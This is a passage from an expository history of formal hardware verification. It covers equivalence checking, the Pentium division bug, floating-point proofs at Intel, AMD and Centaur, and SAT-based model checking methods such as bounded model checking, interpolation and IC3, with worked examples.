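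IBM needed such checks because its engineers optimised processors largely by hand. Baumgartner, Mony and colleagues report in *Scalable Sequential Equivalence Checking across Arbitrary Design Transformations* that without them, a change that moved registers often meant rerunning the whole functional verification. Design teams sometimes kept an inferior circuit to avoid risking a late bug. IBM's tool, SixthSense, identifies gates in the two versions that may be equivalent, merges them provisionally and then tries to prove that each merge is correct. If a proof fails, it separates those gates and starts another round. By 2006 it could handle designs with tens of thousands of registers, whereas combinational checks worked on whole chips.

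Here, using the earlier version as the specification takes some extra work. A design with an extra pipeline stage produces its output one clock cycle later. A block with clock gating, which stops the clock to save power when the block is idle, may harmlessly produce different outputs during that time. IBM's engineers had to specify which differences to ignore and which inputs to exclude, and Baumgartner and colleagues say that such input constraints need checking separately. These conditions are small compared with a specification of the whole block, but engineers still have to get them right.

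*RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence*, by KiranKumar, Gupta and Bindumadhava, describes more uses that Intel engineers found for the same idea. When they added an instruction to a graphics design, they disabled it and proved that the rest behaved as in the previous generation. They did the same with "chicken bits", switches that let the maker turn off a doubtful feature after manufacture. They also avoided repeating old proofs. Proving all the arithmetic operations again for each new model took three to five days, and a full run occupied ten machines. Comparing the new RTL with a version that had already passed took less than an hour on one machine.

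### Comparing a C program with RTL

Some design teams write a model of the chip in C or a similar language before they write the RTL. According to Hu, many leading companies make this model accurate for every pin and clock cycle. With such a model, the tool is again comparing two pieces of logic. If the model does not represent clock cycles, the tool has to compare outputs at some other point. *Sequential Equivalence Checking Beyond Clock Gating Verification* describes comparing them at the end of a transaction, once the model and the RTL have both finished the same piece of work.

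Software adds a difficulty because a program's branches and loops determine which statements run, whereas every gate in a circuit has an output at all times. Hu's example is a C function that counts how many of seven numbers equal a given key. Each comparison may succeed or fail, so even this tiny program has $2^7 = 128$ paths. Examining paths one by one soon becomes infeasible for larger programs, and merging them can produce enormous formulas.

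Cutpoints help here too. Hu reports a comparison between a C model and a circuit that finds where each Intel instruction ends in a stream of bytes. The C model worked through the instructions one at a time, while the circuit tried all possible starting positions at once. With 251 instructions and the smallest input buffer, the proof took 309 seconds without cutpoints and 0.64 seconds with them. With a buffer a third larger, the proof without cutpoints ran out of memory, while the proof with them took 1.09 seconds. But good cutpoints are harder to find in software, because a random input exercises only one path through the program and gives no values for the others.

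Sometimes it isn't clear what "equivalent" should mean. Hu gives the example of comparing an ideal signal-processing algorithm with an imprecise circuit that users have judged good enough. A tool can check a numerical tolerance if someone supplies one, but the algorithm alone doesn't determine how much error users will accept.

### Use on whole chips, and errors in both versions

Baumgartner and colleagues called combinational equivalence checking by far the most widely used form of formal verification in industry, and Hu wrote that it had completely replaced the old simulations of RTL against gates. In *Formal Hardware Verification*, Seger (2015) reported that at Intel 100% of a design went through formal equivalence checking before tape-out, when the finished layout is sent for mask-making, and that every design engineer could run the check. Clarke and colleagues had wanted tools that engineers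 without formal training could use, and it must have helped that equivalence checking rarely requires users to write a formula.

Equivalence checking also copes well with change. Seger's example is a design of 3.5 million lines of RTL, counting comments and blank lines, in which designers changed 250,000 lines in one week. Hand-written properties can go out of date when the RTL changes this quickly, but an equivalence checker uses the latest RTL as its reference.

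For the same reason, equivalence checking cannot find an error present in both versions, such as the wrong condition in the running-total block. Jiang and Villa distinguish it from property checking, which tests whether the design is what the designer wanted rather than whether it is the same as at the previous stage. A C model written by a different person can expose some departures from what the designer wanted, since two people are less likely to make the same mistake, but the model and the design can still share a misunderstanding of the requirements.

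Seger's diagram of the design process shows a solid formal link from the RTL down to the layout, but question marks at the earlier steps, where architects turn product ideas into a written description and then into RTL. Equivalence checking can't verify those steps because there is no earlier formal version to compare the RTL with.

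## 1994 to 2009: the Pentium division bug and proofs against the floating-point standard

For arithmetic, an exact specification exists before anyone writes the RTL. Since 1985, an industry standard, IEEE 754, has defined the correct result of a floating-point division. In 1994, Intel learned that it could be costly to sell a processor, the Pentium, whose divider sometimes returned a different result.

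### Division by lookup table

A floating-point number is a significand with a fixed number of bits, multiplied by a power of two. The main step in dividing two such numbers is dividing their significands, which lie between 1 and 2.

Intel's earlier processors did this much as people do on paper and produced one bit of the quotient per clock cycle. The Pentium, released in 1993, used radix-4 SRT division, named after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who invented it independently in the late 1950s. It works in base four, so each step yields two bits. From the current remainder $p_k$ and the divisor $d$, the circuit chooses a digit $q_k$ and computes the next remainder:

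$$p_{k+1} = 4(p_k - q_k d), \qquad \frac{p_0}{d} = q_0 + \frac{q_1}{4} + \frac{q_2}{16} + \dots$$

The digits are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 instead of 0 to 3. If a digit is slightly too large, a negative digit in the next step can correct it, just as three tens minus one make 29. The circuit can therefore look up each digit in a table using only approximate values of $p_k$ and $d$.

*The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) derives the limit of this tolerance. Later digits can contribute at most $d(2 + \frac{2}{4} + \frac{2}{16} + \dots) = \frac{8}{3}d$, so every remainder must satisfy $|p_k| \le \frac{8}{3}d$. Once a wrong digit pushes the remainder past this bound, no later digits can correct the quotient.

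*Intel's $475 million error* (Shirriff, 2024) describes the Pentium's division table, which has 2,048 entries. Four bits of the divisor select a column and seven bits of the remainder select a row, so each row covers a range of 1/8. To save time, the circuit stores the remainder as two numbers without adding them together, and adds only their leading bits to find the row. Ignoring the other bits can make the row one too low, so the table has to allow for this error.

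### 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727

Tim Coe, an engineer at Vitesse Semiconductor who worked out the Pentium's algorithm from its wrong answers, found the best-known example, 4195835 divided by 3145727. Scaling both numbers to lie between 1 and 2 gives a dividend of $4195835/2^{22} \approx 1.000365$ and a divisor of $3145727/2^{21} \approx 1.4999995$. Their quotient is half that of the original numbers.

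| Step $k$ | Remainder $p_k$ | Digit from the faulty table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00037 | 1 |
| 1 | −1.99854 | −1 |
| 2 | −1.99415 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.97662 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.90647 | −1 |
| 5 | −1.62589 | −1 |
| 6 | −0.50358 | −1 |
| 7 | 3.98568 | 2 |
| 8 | 3.94271 | **0** (should be 2) |

All these remainders are within the bound, which is just under 4 for this divisor. In step 7 the remainder belongs in the row that starts at 3.875, but because of the ignored bits the circuit reads the row below, at 3.75, where the table correctly holds a 2. In step 8 the circuit reads the row at 3.875, which should also hold a 2 but holds a 0.

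The next remainder is therefore $4 \times 3.94271 = 15.77$. The format holds only values from −8 to 8, so 15.77 wraps around to −0.23, and the circuit continues the division with that value. After doubling, the answer is 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

Five of the 2,048 entries were wrong in this way, but only about one random division in nine billion gave a wrong result. Edelman proves that the circuit can reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it, as it did here in step 7. He also gives a new proof of a result by Coe and Ping Tak Peter Tang that this can happen only if the divisor has ones in positions 5 to 10 after the binary point, as does the divisor above, which begins 1.0111111111.

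### Why the entries were missing

Intel explained the bug in a paper dated 30 November 1994, Sharangpani and Barton's *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor*. According to the passage quoted in Janeba's *The Pentium Problem* (1995), engineers wrote a script to load the table into the chip's logic array, and an error in the script left out a few entries. Janeba also mentions a competing story, in which somebody had "proved" that the circuit would never use those entries.

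Thirty years later Shirriff examined the array under a microscope and reconstructed the table from the positions of its transistors. He found 16 missing entries, of which 11 were harmless. All 16 lie along the upper edge of the table, where $p = \frac{8}{3}d$. Because the circuit may read one row too low, a designer has to shift some of the table's boundaries down by 1/8, but the upper edge must stay where it is. The upper edge of Intel's table follows the shifted line as closely as its steps allow, a pattern that a copying error would be unlikely to produce. Shirriff suspects that the "script" was the program that calculated the table, and that it used the wrong bound. He has not seen that program, so this is a guess, but the evidence for a mathematical mistake looks strong.

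The difference matters for verification. If a script had damaged a correct table, an equivalence checker could have exposed the error by comparing the logic array with the original. If the table was wrong from the start, the two would have matched, and someone would have had to check the table against the mathematics of division to find the error.

Shirriff found that Intel's corrected table has a 2 in all the formerly unused entries, not just in the five harmful ones. It therefore no longer mattered which entries were needed. The change also simplified the logic, reducing it from 112 rows of transistors to 74.

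### How often would a user notice?

Intel's own tests had revealed the fault by May 1994, and the company quietly corrected the design. In October Thomas Nicely, a mathematician who was adding up reciprocals of prime numbers, found that three different Pentiums got 1/824,633,702,441 wrong. His emails reached the internet and then the press. Intel at first offered new chips only to customers who could show they needed the accuracy. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December, and a week later Intel agreed to replace any faulty chip on request. Intel took a $475 million charge against its earnings.

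Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter a division error once in 27,000 years, while IBM Research (1994) estimated once every 24 days.

| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error per division | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Divisions per user per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Time between errors | About 27,000 years | 24 days |

Intel assumed that all bit patterns were equally likely. IBM objected that people work with short decimal numbers, whose sums and differences often land just below a round number. For example, a computer gives 4.1 − 1.1 as slightly less than 3, and the binary form of that result has the long row of ones that a divisor must have to trigger the bug. The objection is good but accounts for a factor of only 90. The other factor, 4,200, comes from IBM's assumption that users spend 15 minutes a day on intensive recalculation. A spreadsheet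 that recalculates mostly repeats the same divisions, so it adds few new chances to hit a bad pair.

IBM also sold a competing processor. Shirriff mostly sides with Intel, and notes that Nicely appears to be the only person who ran into the bug in actual use. But anyone could reproduce it with Coe's numbers and the Windows calculator, and customers could reasonably expect a processor to divide correctly. Intel could not cite an agreed tolerance for wrong quotients, because the standard allows none.

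### The standard as a specification

IEEE 754 grew out of an Intel product, the 8087 arithmetic chip, and most later processors implement it. Its central rule is that the processor must return the result it would get by calculating with unlimited precision and then rounding once. For division, with $\mathrm{rnd}_m$ for rounding in mode $m$,

$$\mathrm{fdiv}_m(a, b) = \mathrm{rnd}_m\!\left(\frac{a}{b}\right).$$

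Rounding has an exact definition too. Rounding down, for instance, gives the largest number in the format that is not above the exact value. The standard also has rules for special cases such as division by zero, and for the flags that report an inexact or very small result. Harrison (2007), in *Floating-Point Verification*, remarks that the standard specifies many operations almost completely. An engineer verifying a divider therefore doesn't have to ask the customer, the architect or the designer what it should do.

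The formula contains a division, which seems unhelpful in a specification for a divider. It is easy to remove. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are positive, the circuit returns $Q$, and the next larger number in the format is $Q + u$. Then $Q$ is the correct result of rounding down exactly when $Q \le a/b < Q + u$. Multiplying by $b$ turns this into a condition on the remainder:

$$0 \le a - Qb < ub.$$

For rounding to the nearest number, the condition is $|a - Qb| \le ub/2$, with a rule for ties and a tighter limit when $Q$ is a power of two. To test this, a checker needs only multiplication and subtraction. For Coe's numbers in the common 64-bit format, the limit on the remainder $|a - Qb|$ is about $3.5 \times 10^{-10}$, but the faulty Pentium's quotient gives a remainder of 256.

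To apply this to SRT division, let $Q_k$ be the quotient from the first $k$ digits. Edelman shows by induction that $p_0 - Q_k d = p_k/4^k$. So if the table keeps every remainder within its bound, $Q_k$ is within $\frac{8}{3}/4^k$ of the exact quotient. The proof then has two parts, showing that the table preserves the bound and that the final rounding is right.

The table can be checked entry by entry. In the column for Coe's divisor, $d$ lies between 1.4375 and 1.5, and the faulty entry covers remainders from 3.875 up. The bound allows remainders of almost 4 in this column, so the entry must hold a usable digit. If it held 0, the next remainder would be at least 15.5. This check would have caught the bug without anyone working out how the circuit could reach the entry.

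Testing does not offer this protection. Edelman quotes Vaughan Pratt as observing that testers who believe an entry is unreachable will not try to write a test for it. A check based only on the bound, however, can be too strict. Edelman's diagram of the table has five entries near the bottom that the circuit never reads, and a check that does not allow for this might reject a correct table.

### Checking numbers instead of bits

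Bryant, whose decision diagrams had made model checking practical for larger circuits, used them to check that a division table keeps remainders in range. A complete arithmetic unit was harder to check because these diagrams grow exponentially for multiplication. The equation $p_{k+1} = 4(p_k - q_k d)$ is short as a statement about numbers, but it becomes a set of very large formulas when written out for each bit.

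Word-level model checking uses diagrams that can represent functions whose values are integers, not just true or false. One kind splits a function $f$ on a bit $x$ as $f = f_0 + x(f_1 - f_0)$, where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are its values for $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. For an $n$-bit number, $f_1 - f_0$ is always a constant power of two, so the diagram needs only $n$ vertices. Splitting the product $ab$ on the bits of $a$ leaves constant multiples of $b$, which can all share one diagram if the program records constant factors separately. A model checker can then test an equation between integers without first describing each bit of the product.

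Intel was already funding this research when the division bug became public. According to O'Leary, the company formed a formal verification research group early in 1995, saw a demonstration of word-level model checking by mid-year, and applied it in 1995 and 1996 to functional blocks of its next processor, the Pentium Pro. In 1997 a bug still turned up in the Pentium Pro's instruction for storing a floating-point number as an integer. Over the next year the group verified the complete floating-point unit against high-level specifications, this time with a machine-checked argument that the proofs of the parts together proved the whole.

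### Theorem proving at AMD and for Intel's Itanium

Engineers can state the standard's rule directly in a theorem prover, because its logic can include real numbers. AMD used this approach for the K5, its competitor to the Pentium. J Strother Moore, Tom Lynch and Matt Kaufmann used the theorem prover ACL2 to prove that the K5's division program returns the exact quotient, correctly rounded. The program runs in microcode, the processor's internal instructions. It improves an approximate reciprocal instead of finding the quotient digit by digit, so checking an SRT table would not have helped. A correctness proof for the Pentium would have to establish the same theorem, because the standard doesn't specify a method. Harrison also lists later proofs by David Russinoff at AMD and Jun Sawada at IBM.

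Harrison worked on Intel's Itanium processors, using a theorem prover called HOL Light. The Itanium divides and takes square roots by repeated multiplication and addition. *Formal verification of floating-point arithmetic at Intel* (Harrison, 2006) explains that this method easily gets close to the right answer, and that the hard part is the last rounding.

Suppose the exact square root of $a$ is just below the midpoint between two neighbouring floating-point numbers, and the program's last unrounded value $S$ is just above it. The two values may differ by very little, but they round to different numbers. To rule this out for rounding to nearest, it is enough to prove for every midpoint $m$ that

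$$|\sqrt{a} - S| < |\sqrt{a} - m|.$$

An ordinary error estimate proves this for nearly all inputs. The exceptions are those whose square roots are extremely close to a midpoint, and Harrison's program finds them by solving equations in whole numbers. One of his examples is $2^{25}m = k^2 - 7$, where $m$ now stands for the input's bits read as an integer. The left side is even, so $k$ must be odd. Writing $k = 2j + 1$ and dividing by two gives $2^{24}m = 2j^2 + 2j - 3$, which is impossible because the left side is even and the right side is odd. When an equation does have solutions, the program lists them and checks each one.

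These proofs assume that the basic operations work. In Harrison's slides, the correctness of a sine program depends on the multiply-add instruction, which depends on the logic gates, and he comments that proving his assumptions is "someone else's job". The standard helps less directly with a sine program than with the basic operations, because somebody has to choose the program's error bound. Proving that bound takes a good deal of pure mathematics.

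### Symbolic trajectory evaluation

Proving properties of the gates required a method that could handle very large circuits. One such method, symbolic simulation, runs a circuit on variables instead of fixed bits. For example, given inputs $p$ and $q$, a one-bit adder produces the carry $p \wedge q$ and the sum $p \oplus q$, so one run covers all four cases.

Symbolic trajectory evaluation, which Seger and Bryant developed in the early 1990s, adds the value X, for "unknown", to the usual 0 and 1. An "and" gate with inputs 0 and X outputs 0, because the unknown input makes no difference. With inputs 1 and X, it outputs X. A result proved with X on a wire holds whether that wire carries 0 or 1, so the program needs no variable for that wire.

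For example, to prove that the running-total block from the first section keeps its total when no number arrives, the engineer sets `has_new_i` to 0, assigns the variables $s_0$ to $s_{31}$ to the register's 32 bits, and sets all 32 bits of `new_i` to X. In the corrected design, the next total is again $s_0$ to $s_{31}$, which proves the property for every value of `new_i`. The faulty design tests `new_i`, so the X spreads into the total and the proof fails. An X in the result doesn't always indicate a bug. The engineer may have set too many bits to X, and then has to replace some of them with variables.

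Properties in this method have the form "if these signals have these values at these ticks, then those signals will have those values at those ticks", and can cover only a fixed number of ticks. Arithmetic pipelines fit this pattern because a result comes out a known number of cycles after the operands enter. Schubert says in *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* that the method has this restriction but handles much larger circuits than traditional symbolic model checkers do.

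Intel combined it with theorem proving in a system called Forte. O'Leary's circuit for $A \cdot B + C$, introduced in the first section, shows how the pieces fit together. The circuit first recodes $B$ as a row of small digits $E_n$, each worth $2^{kn}$. In base four, for instance, 7 becomes the digits 2 and −1, since $7 = 2 \cdot 4 - 1$. It multiplies $A$ by each digit to get a partial product, adds up the partial products, and finally adds $C$. Symbolic trajectory evaluation checks each of these stages bit by bit. The theorem prover supplies facts that translate bits into numbers, for example that the output of a bit-level adder, read as an integer, is the sum of its inputs. Leaving out the clock ticks, it can then derive

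$$R = \sum_n (A \cdot E_n)\,2^{kn} + C = A \sum_n E_n 2^{kn} + C = A \cdot B + C.$$

The middle step is the distributive law of school algebra. People already know how multiplication breaks down into smaller multiplications and additions, so no tool has to build a decision diagram for the whole product. The theorem prover checks that the engineers have applied this knowledge correctly.

Intel put a layer between these statements and the RTL. The layer records the signal names and timing of each design. A new processor needs a new layer, but much of the rest can be reused. This works because the meaning of multiplication doesn't change from one processor to the next.

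### Pentium 4

The Pentium 4, launched in November 2000, was the first processor on which Intel used formal verification on a large scale during the design project. Its RTL ran to more than a million lines, far too much to verify completely. Bentley reports in *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* (2001) that the team concentrated on the floating-point units and the instruction decoder because bugs in these areas had previously reached finished chips.

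By the time Intel sent the design to be manufactured, the team had over 10,000 proofs and had used them to find over 100 of the 7,855 logic bugs recorded in the project. Simulation found 5,809, and engineers reading the code found 1,554. Bentley argues that the proofs were still valuable because he believes no other activity before manufacturing would have found about 20 of the bugs they revealed.

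Two of these could have caused another recall. In one, the adder reported a carry that had not occurred. In the other, the multiplier sometimes set its "sticky bit" incorrectly when rounding up. This bit records whether any discarded digits were nonzero, and so whether the result has to be rounded up. Bentley puts the chance of triggering the multiplier error with random operands at 1 in $5 \times 10^{20}$. A finished chip performing a billion random multiplications per second would take about 16,000 years on average to trigger it, and the whole project's simulations amounted to only a few minutes of running time on a real processor.

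Schubert, writing in 2003, counts about 14,000 specifications and 18 critical bugs found before the first silicon. Up to that point, nobody had found a design error in the parts the team had verified. Before manufacturing, the team aimed to prove only the most critical 25% of properties in two-thirds of the chip, and it left the remaining third until afterwards.

Schubert's figures also show how much work a proof could take when there was no standard theorem to reuse. One property required the memory unit to clear instructions from a set of registers when their execution should stop. The first proof took about 12 person-quarters, or three years for one person, because the engineers had to split the property into many smaller ones. With a newer version of symbolic trajectory evaluation, which can handle runs of any length, moving the proof to a later model took 5 person-quarters, and the next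 move took 1.5.

### Core i7: proofs instead of tests

On the Pentium 4, Intel used proofs in addition to a full programme of simulation. On the Core i7, it used them as the main way to check the execution cluster, the part of each core that carries out calculations. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (2009) that the project took about twenty person-years, with five to eight people working on it at any time. They say the team was about as large as a normal testing team for such a cluster, or perhaps slightly larger.

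The cluster implements more than 2,700 microinstructions, the simple internal operations into which a processor translates its programs. For each one, the team proved a statement of the form

$$D \wedge D_E \wedge D_I \Rightarrow \mathit{wb} = \mathit{spec}(\mathit{op}, \mathit{src}).$$

Here $\mathit{src}$ is the source data, $\mathit{wb}$ is the result the circuit writes back, and $\mathit{spec}$ defines the result that operation $\mathit{op}$ should produce. $D$ contains basic conditions, such as the operation having started. $D_E$ contains assumptions about neighbouring parts of the chip, and $D_I$ contains assumptions about the cluster's own control logic. The team had to prove $D_I$ separately, which took a list of about 800 conditions that hold in every state the cluster can reach. Much of the list's length came from clock gating, because the team could not assume that a given register's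 clock was running.

The assumptions about neighbours also needed checking, so the team automatically translated all of them into checks that ran during simulations of the complete chip. When the rest of the chip violated an assumption, the engineers found out and corrected it. Kaivola and colleagues call this extremely useful.

The project's engineers still used simulation extensively to get the early design working, did a moderate amount of stress testing, and relied on simulation temporarily where proofs were late. They dropped coverage-driven testing, which is normally the main form of testing. It involves listing all the situations engineers consider interesting and generating random inputs until the tests have produced nearly all of them.

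Kaivola and colleagues explain why adding some proofs to such a programme saves so little. Testers hope that tests for the situations on their list will also exercise the ones they forgot. If they stopped testing an item because it had been proved, they would lose these accidental discoveries, so they have to keep testing it. Proofs done on top of thorough testing also seem to add little for the effort, because testing has already found most of the bugs. Formal verification is therefore most worthwhile when it replaces the tests for a whole component, and the team could attempt this because it had inherited methods and code from earlier projects.

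Three bugs reached the first silicon, the fewest of any cluster of the chip. Full-chip simulation caught two more that the proofs had missed.

| What went wrong | Where caught | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A floating-point store signalled an event incorrectly for negative infinity | Silicon | The specification left the condition open |
| A 64-bit mode setting for one thread overwrote the other thread's | Silicon | Nobody had done the proof yet |
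| A load across an address boundary raised the wrong kind of fault | Silicon | The cluster followed its protocol with the memory unit, but the protocol was wrong |
| An underflow raised the precision flag when the result was exact | Full-chip simulation | Design and specification both came from an earlier project and missed a change |
| Reading certain constants corrupted the flags of a later comparison | Full-chip simulation | Nobody had done the proof yet |

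Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five to incorrect specifications and two to late proofs. All five concerned flags, faults, settings or the boundaries between units, rather than the value of a sum, product or quotient. The engineers had to write much of the specification for these areas themselves. They had two volumes of instruction manuals to work from, but internal operations missing from the manuals often lacked precise documentation and took the most effort. The manuals could also mislead, because they leave undefined some results that older software relies on.

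The underflow bug is a kind of failure that equivalence checking also allows. The specification was a separate text from the design, but it had the same origin and contained the same mistake. Kaivola and colleagues think comparing their specifications with the reference model used in simulation would probably have exposed at least two of the three errors.

### Centaur: from circuits to microcode

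Smaller companies than Intel also used formal verification for arithmetic. Centaur Technology, a small designer of x86 processors, used ACL2 to prove that its integer, media and floating-point units carried out their microinstructions correctly. *Microcode Verification* (Davis, Slobodova and Swords, 2014) describes how the company then reused the specifications from these proofs to verify microcode programs.

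A processor executes its more complicated instructions by running small microcode programs stored on the chip. To prove anything about such a program, an engineer needs an exact definition of what each of its microinstructions does. Centaur already had definitions for many of them, because it had used them as specifications in the circuit proofs. The microcode team could therefore rely on the hardware to behave as those definitions said. Davis and colleagues believed this was the first time anyone had connected hardware and microcode proofs in this way for an industrial design.

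They break a program into blocks. For each block, they prove that if execution starts at the first instruction and a stated precondition holds, the machine ends in the state the specification describes. They then combine these results into theorems about longer stretches of code. For a loop that clears memory, the precondition requires valid addresses and a counter above zero. One proof covers the last pass, another covers any earlier pass, and induction on the counter extends these results to the whole loop.

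One of the programs divides a 128-bit integer by a 64-bit integer in 54 instructions. A quotient $q$ and remainder $r$ for $n$ divided by $d$ are correct when $n = qd + r$ and $0 \le r < d$, a condition that again contains no division. The proof used 11 blocks. Another program, about 800 lines long, decompresses data while the processor starts up, and its proof needed about 50 blocks. The engineers had no outside standard to follow for this program. The compression format and the program kept changing during the project, so they relied on automatic reruns to detect when a proof no longer matched the code.

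The proofs only partly connected the model to the hardware. The model executes microinstructions one after another, but the processor reorders them and tracks which results are ready. Davis and colleagues had proofs for many individual operations, but not for the mechanism that makes reordered execution look sequential.

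## 1999 to 2011: model checking with satisfiability solvers

Intel's Core i7 engineers had to supply about 800 conditions that hold in every state their circuit can reach. Over the same years, researchers developed programs that could find many such conditions automatically. These programs use a satisfiability solver instead of storing the set of reachable states as a decision diagram. A solver needs to find only one solution to a formula, or show that there is none, whereas a diagram has to represent every solution.

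### Bounded model checking

The change began with bounded model checking, which Biere, Cimatti and colleagues proposed in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (1999). The method looks for a bug that shows up within $k$ clock ticks. A program makes a separate copy of the registers for each tick, $s_0$ to $s_k$, links neighbouring copies with the transition relation $R$, and requires the property $p$ to fail somewhere:

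$$S_0(s_0) \wedge R(s_0, s_1) \wedge \dots \wedge R(s_{k-1}, s_k) \wedge (\neg p(s_0) \vee \dots \vee \neg p(s_k)).$$

Any solution is a counterexample, because it gives the value of every register and input in a run from a starting state to the failure. If the formula has no solution, no run fails within $k$ ticks.

Take a counter that counts pulses on an input $e$ from 0 to 5 and then returns to 0. Its registers $a$, $b$ and $c$ are worth 4, 2 and 1, and all start at 0:

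$$a' = a \oplus (e \wedge c \wedge (a \vee b)), \qquad b' = b \oplus (e \wedge c \wedge \neg a), \qquad c' = c \oplus e.$$

The property is that the count never reaches 7, written $AG\,\neg(a \wedge b \wedge c)$. For three ticks the formula has 15 variables, made up of four copies of each of the three registers and three copies of the input. Substituting each tick into the next gives the following values.

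| Tick | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | $e_0$ |
| 2 | 0 | $e_0 \wedge e_1$ | $e_0 \oplus e_1$ |
| 3 | 0 | $(e_0 \wedge e_1) \oplus (e_2 \wedge (e_0 \oplus e_1))$ | $e_0 \oplus e_1 \oplus e_2$ |

Since $a$ is 0 throughout, the count can't be 7 and the formula has no solution.

Now suppose the designer forgot the return to 0 and built an ordinary three-bit counter, with $b' = b \oplus (e \wedge c)$ and $a' = a \oplus (e \wedge b \wedge c)$. Its table for the first three ticks is the same, so a search to depth 3 finds nothing wrong with this version either. The solver first finds the bug at $k = 7$, in the run with a pulse at every tick.

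A search that finds no counterexample proves the property only if $k$ ticks are enough to reach every state the design can enter. Five ticks are enough for the correct counter, but engineers rarely know the number for a real design. Biere and colleagues could express the exact number as a formula, but it was a harder kind of formula for which they knew no efficient solver. The length of the longest path that never repeats a state is a safe substitute that an ordinary solver can check, but it can be far larger than necessary. For example, an $n$-bit register that can load any value can reach any of its states in one tick, but a path can visit all $2^n$ of them without repeating one.

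If the property is that something eventually happens, a counterexample must run forever. The formula can describe such a run as a path whose last state leads back to an earlier one. In Biere and colleagues' example, a three-bit shift register should be empty after three shifts, but it mistakenly shifts in a 1 each time instead of a 0. The counterexample is a run in which the register holds 111 at every tick.

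Biere and colleagues tested the method on circuits that they knew decision diagrams handled badly. One was a 16-bit shift-and-add multiplier. The better of two diagram-based checkers ran out of memory at the ninth output bit, while one of the solvers checked all 16 in under 18 minutes, using at most 5 megabytes. In a faulty circuit that shares a resource among 15 users, solvers found the bug within about a second, compared with 24 minutes for the better diagram-based checker.

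### Inductive invariants and k-induction

To prove a property for runs of any length without exploring them, a program can look for an inductive invariant. This is a condition $\mathit{Inv}$ that holds at the start, survives every tick and implies the property:

$$S_0 \Rightarrow \mathit{Inv}, \qquad \mathit{Inv} \wedge R \Rightarrow \mathit{Inv}', \qquad \mathit{Inv} \Rightarrow p.$$

None of these checks spans more than one tick, so they are usually easy for a solver. The difficulty is finding the invariant.

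The counter's property is true, but it can hold before a tick and fail after it if the tick starts from a count the counter never reaches. A count of 6 satisfies the property, and the next tick turns 6 into 7. The counter never reaches 6, but a check of a single tick cannot take this into account. The condition $\neg(a \wedge b)$, which means that the count is below 6, works because it holds at 0, each count from 0 to 5 leads to another in that range, and it excludes 7.

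In *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (2000), Mary Sheeran, Satnam Singh and Gunnar Stålmarck presented $k$-induction, which sometimes avoids the need for an invariant. It combines two checks. The first is a bounded search for a violation of the property in the first $k$ states of every run. The second uses a formula to test whether $k$ good states in a row, starting anywhere, can lead to a bad one. If neither check finds a failure, the property always holds.

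For the counter, $k = 1$ fails because of the step from 6 to 7. With $k = 2$ the solver returns 6, 6, 7, since the count stays at 6 when no pulse arrives, and longer versions of this run make the proof fail for every larger $k$. Requiring all the states in the run to be different fixes this. Only 6 itself leads to 6, so $k = 2$ now proves the property. With that requirement, some $k$ always works for a true property, but it can be huge. Suppose a 32-bit counter also returns to 0 after 5, adds one to any other value, and should never reach its maximum. The unreachable values from 6 upwards form a chain of more than four billion good states that ends in the bad one, so the proof needs a $k$ of more than four billion.

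### Interpolation

McMillan, who wrote SMV, devised a way to obtain an invariant from a bounded search that finds no failure. When a formula has no solution, a solver can produce a proof of this. *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking* (McMillan, 2003) splits the formula in two after the first tick. The first half contains the starting states and one tick, and the second contains the remaining ticks and the failure. A program can quickly derive an interpolant from the solver's proof. The interpolant is a condition on the state at the split that follows from the first half and contradicts the second. It therefore holds in every state reachable in one tick and in no state that can lead to a failure in the remaining ticks.

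The program adds the interpolant's states to the starting states and repeats the search. When a round adds no new states, the accumulated set is an inductive invariant. The interpolants usually include some unreachable states, so a later round may report a failure that can't happen. The program then starts again with a larger $k$.

For the counter, suppose the second half contains one tick. It then describes states 6 and 7, which have failed or can fail at the next tick. The counter can reach 0 or 1 from 0 in one tick, so the interpolant must cover 0 and 1, must exclude 6 and 7, and may cover any of the other states. Suppose it is $\neg a$, which covers 0 to 3. The counter can reach 0 to 4 from those states, and the next interpolant might be $\neg(a \wedge b)$, which covers 0 to 5. Another tick from 0 to 5 reaches no new states, so the proof is complete.

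McMillan tried this on 20 properties of the unit that manages the instruction cache in Sun's PicoJava II processor. Engineers had checked them with decision diagrams, after telling the tool by hand which logic to ignore. McMillan removed those instructions and added a neighbouring unit to make the problems harder. Decision diagrams then proved none of the properties within half an hour, while interpolation proved 19. Beyer, Lee and Wendler (2025), in *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking Revisited*, still count the algorithm as state of the art for hardware.

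### IC3

Bradley (2011), in *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling*, objected that all these methods give the solver large formulas covering many ticks. His algorithm, IC3, gives the solver many small queries, each about a single tick. It keeps a series of sets of states, called frames, $F_0, F_1, \dots, F_k$, where $F_i$ contains at least every state reachable within $i$ ticks. $F_0$ contains the starting states, and the others initially contain all the states that satisfy the property.

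1. The program looks for a state $s$ in the last frame that can lead to a failure at the next tick.
2. It looks for a clause (an "or" of bits and negated bits) that rules out $s$ and as many other states as possible, and that still holds one tick later. It adds the clause to the frames for which it has shown this.
3. If a predecessor of $s$ prevents this, the program tries to rule out the predecessor first. A chain of predecessors that leads back to a starting state is a counterexample.
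4. Once the last frame is safe, the program adds a new one and copies forward every clause that still holds a tick later. If two neighbouring frames end up with the same clauses, they are an inductive invariant.

On the counter, the program finds the state 6, where $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$. The clause $\neg a \vee \neg b \vee c$ rules out only that state. Removing $c$ leaves $\neg a \vee \neg b$, which also rules out 7 and still holds after a tick. The clause can't be shortened further, because $\neg a$ fails when the count goes from 3 to 4, and $\neg b$ fails when it goes from 1 to 2. So the program keeps $\neg a \vee \neg b$, the same invariant as before.

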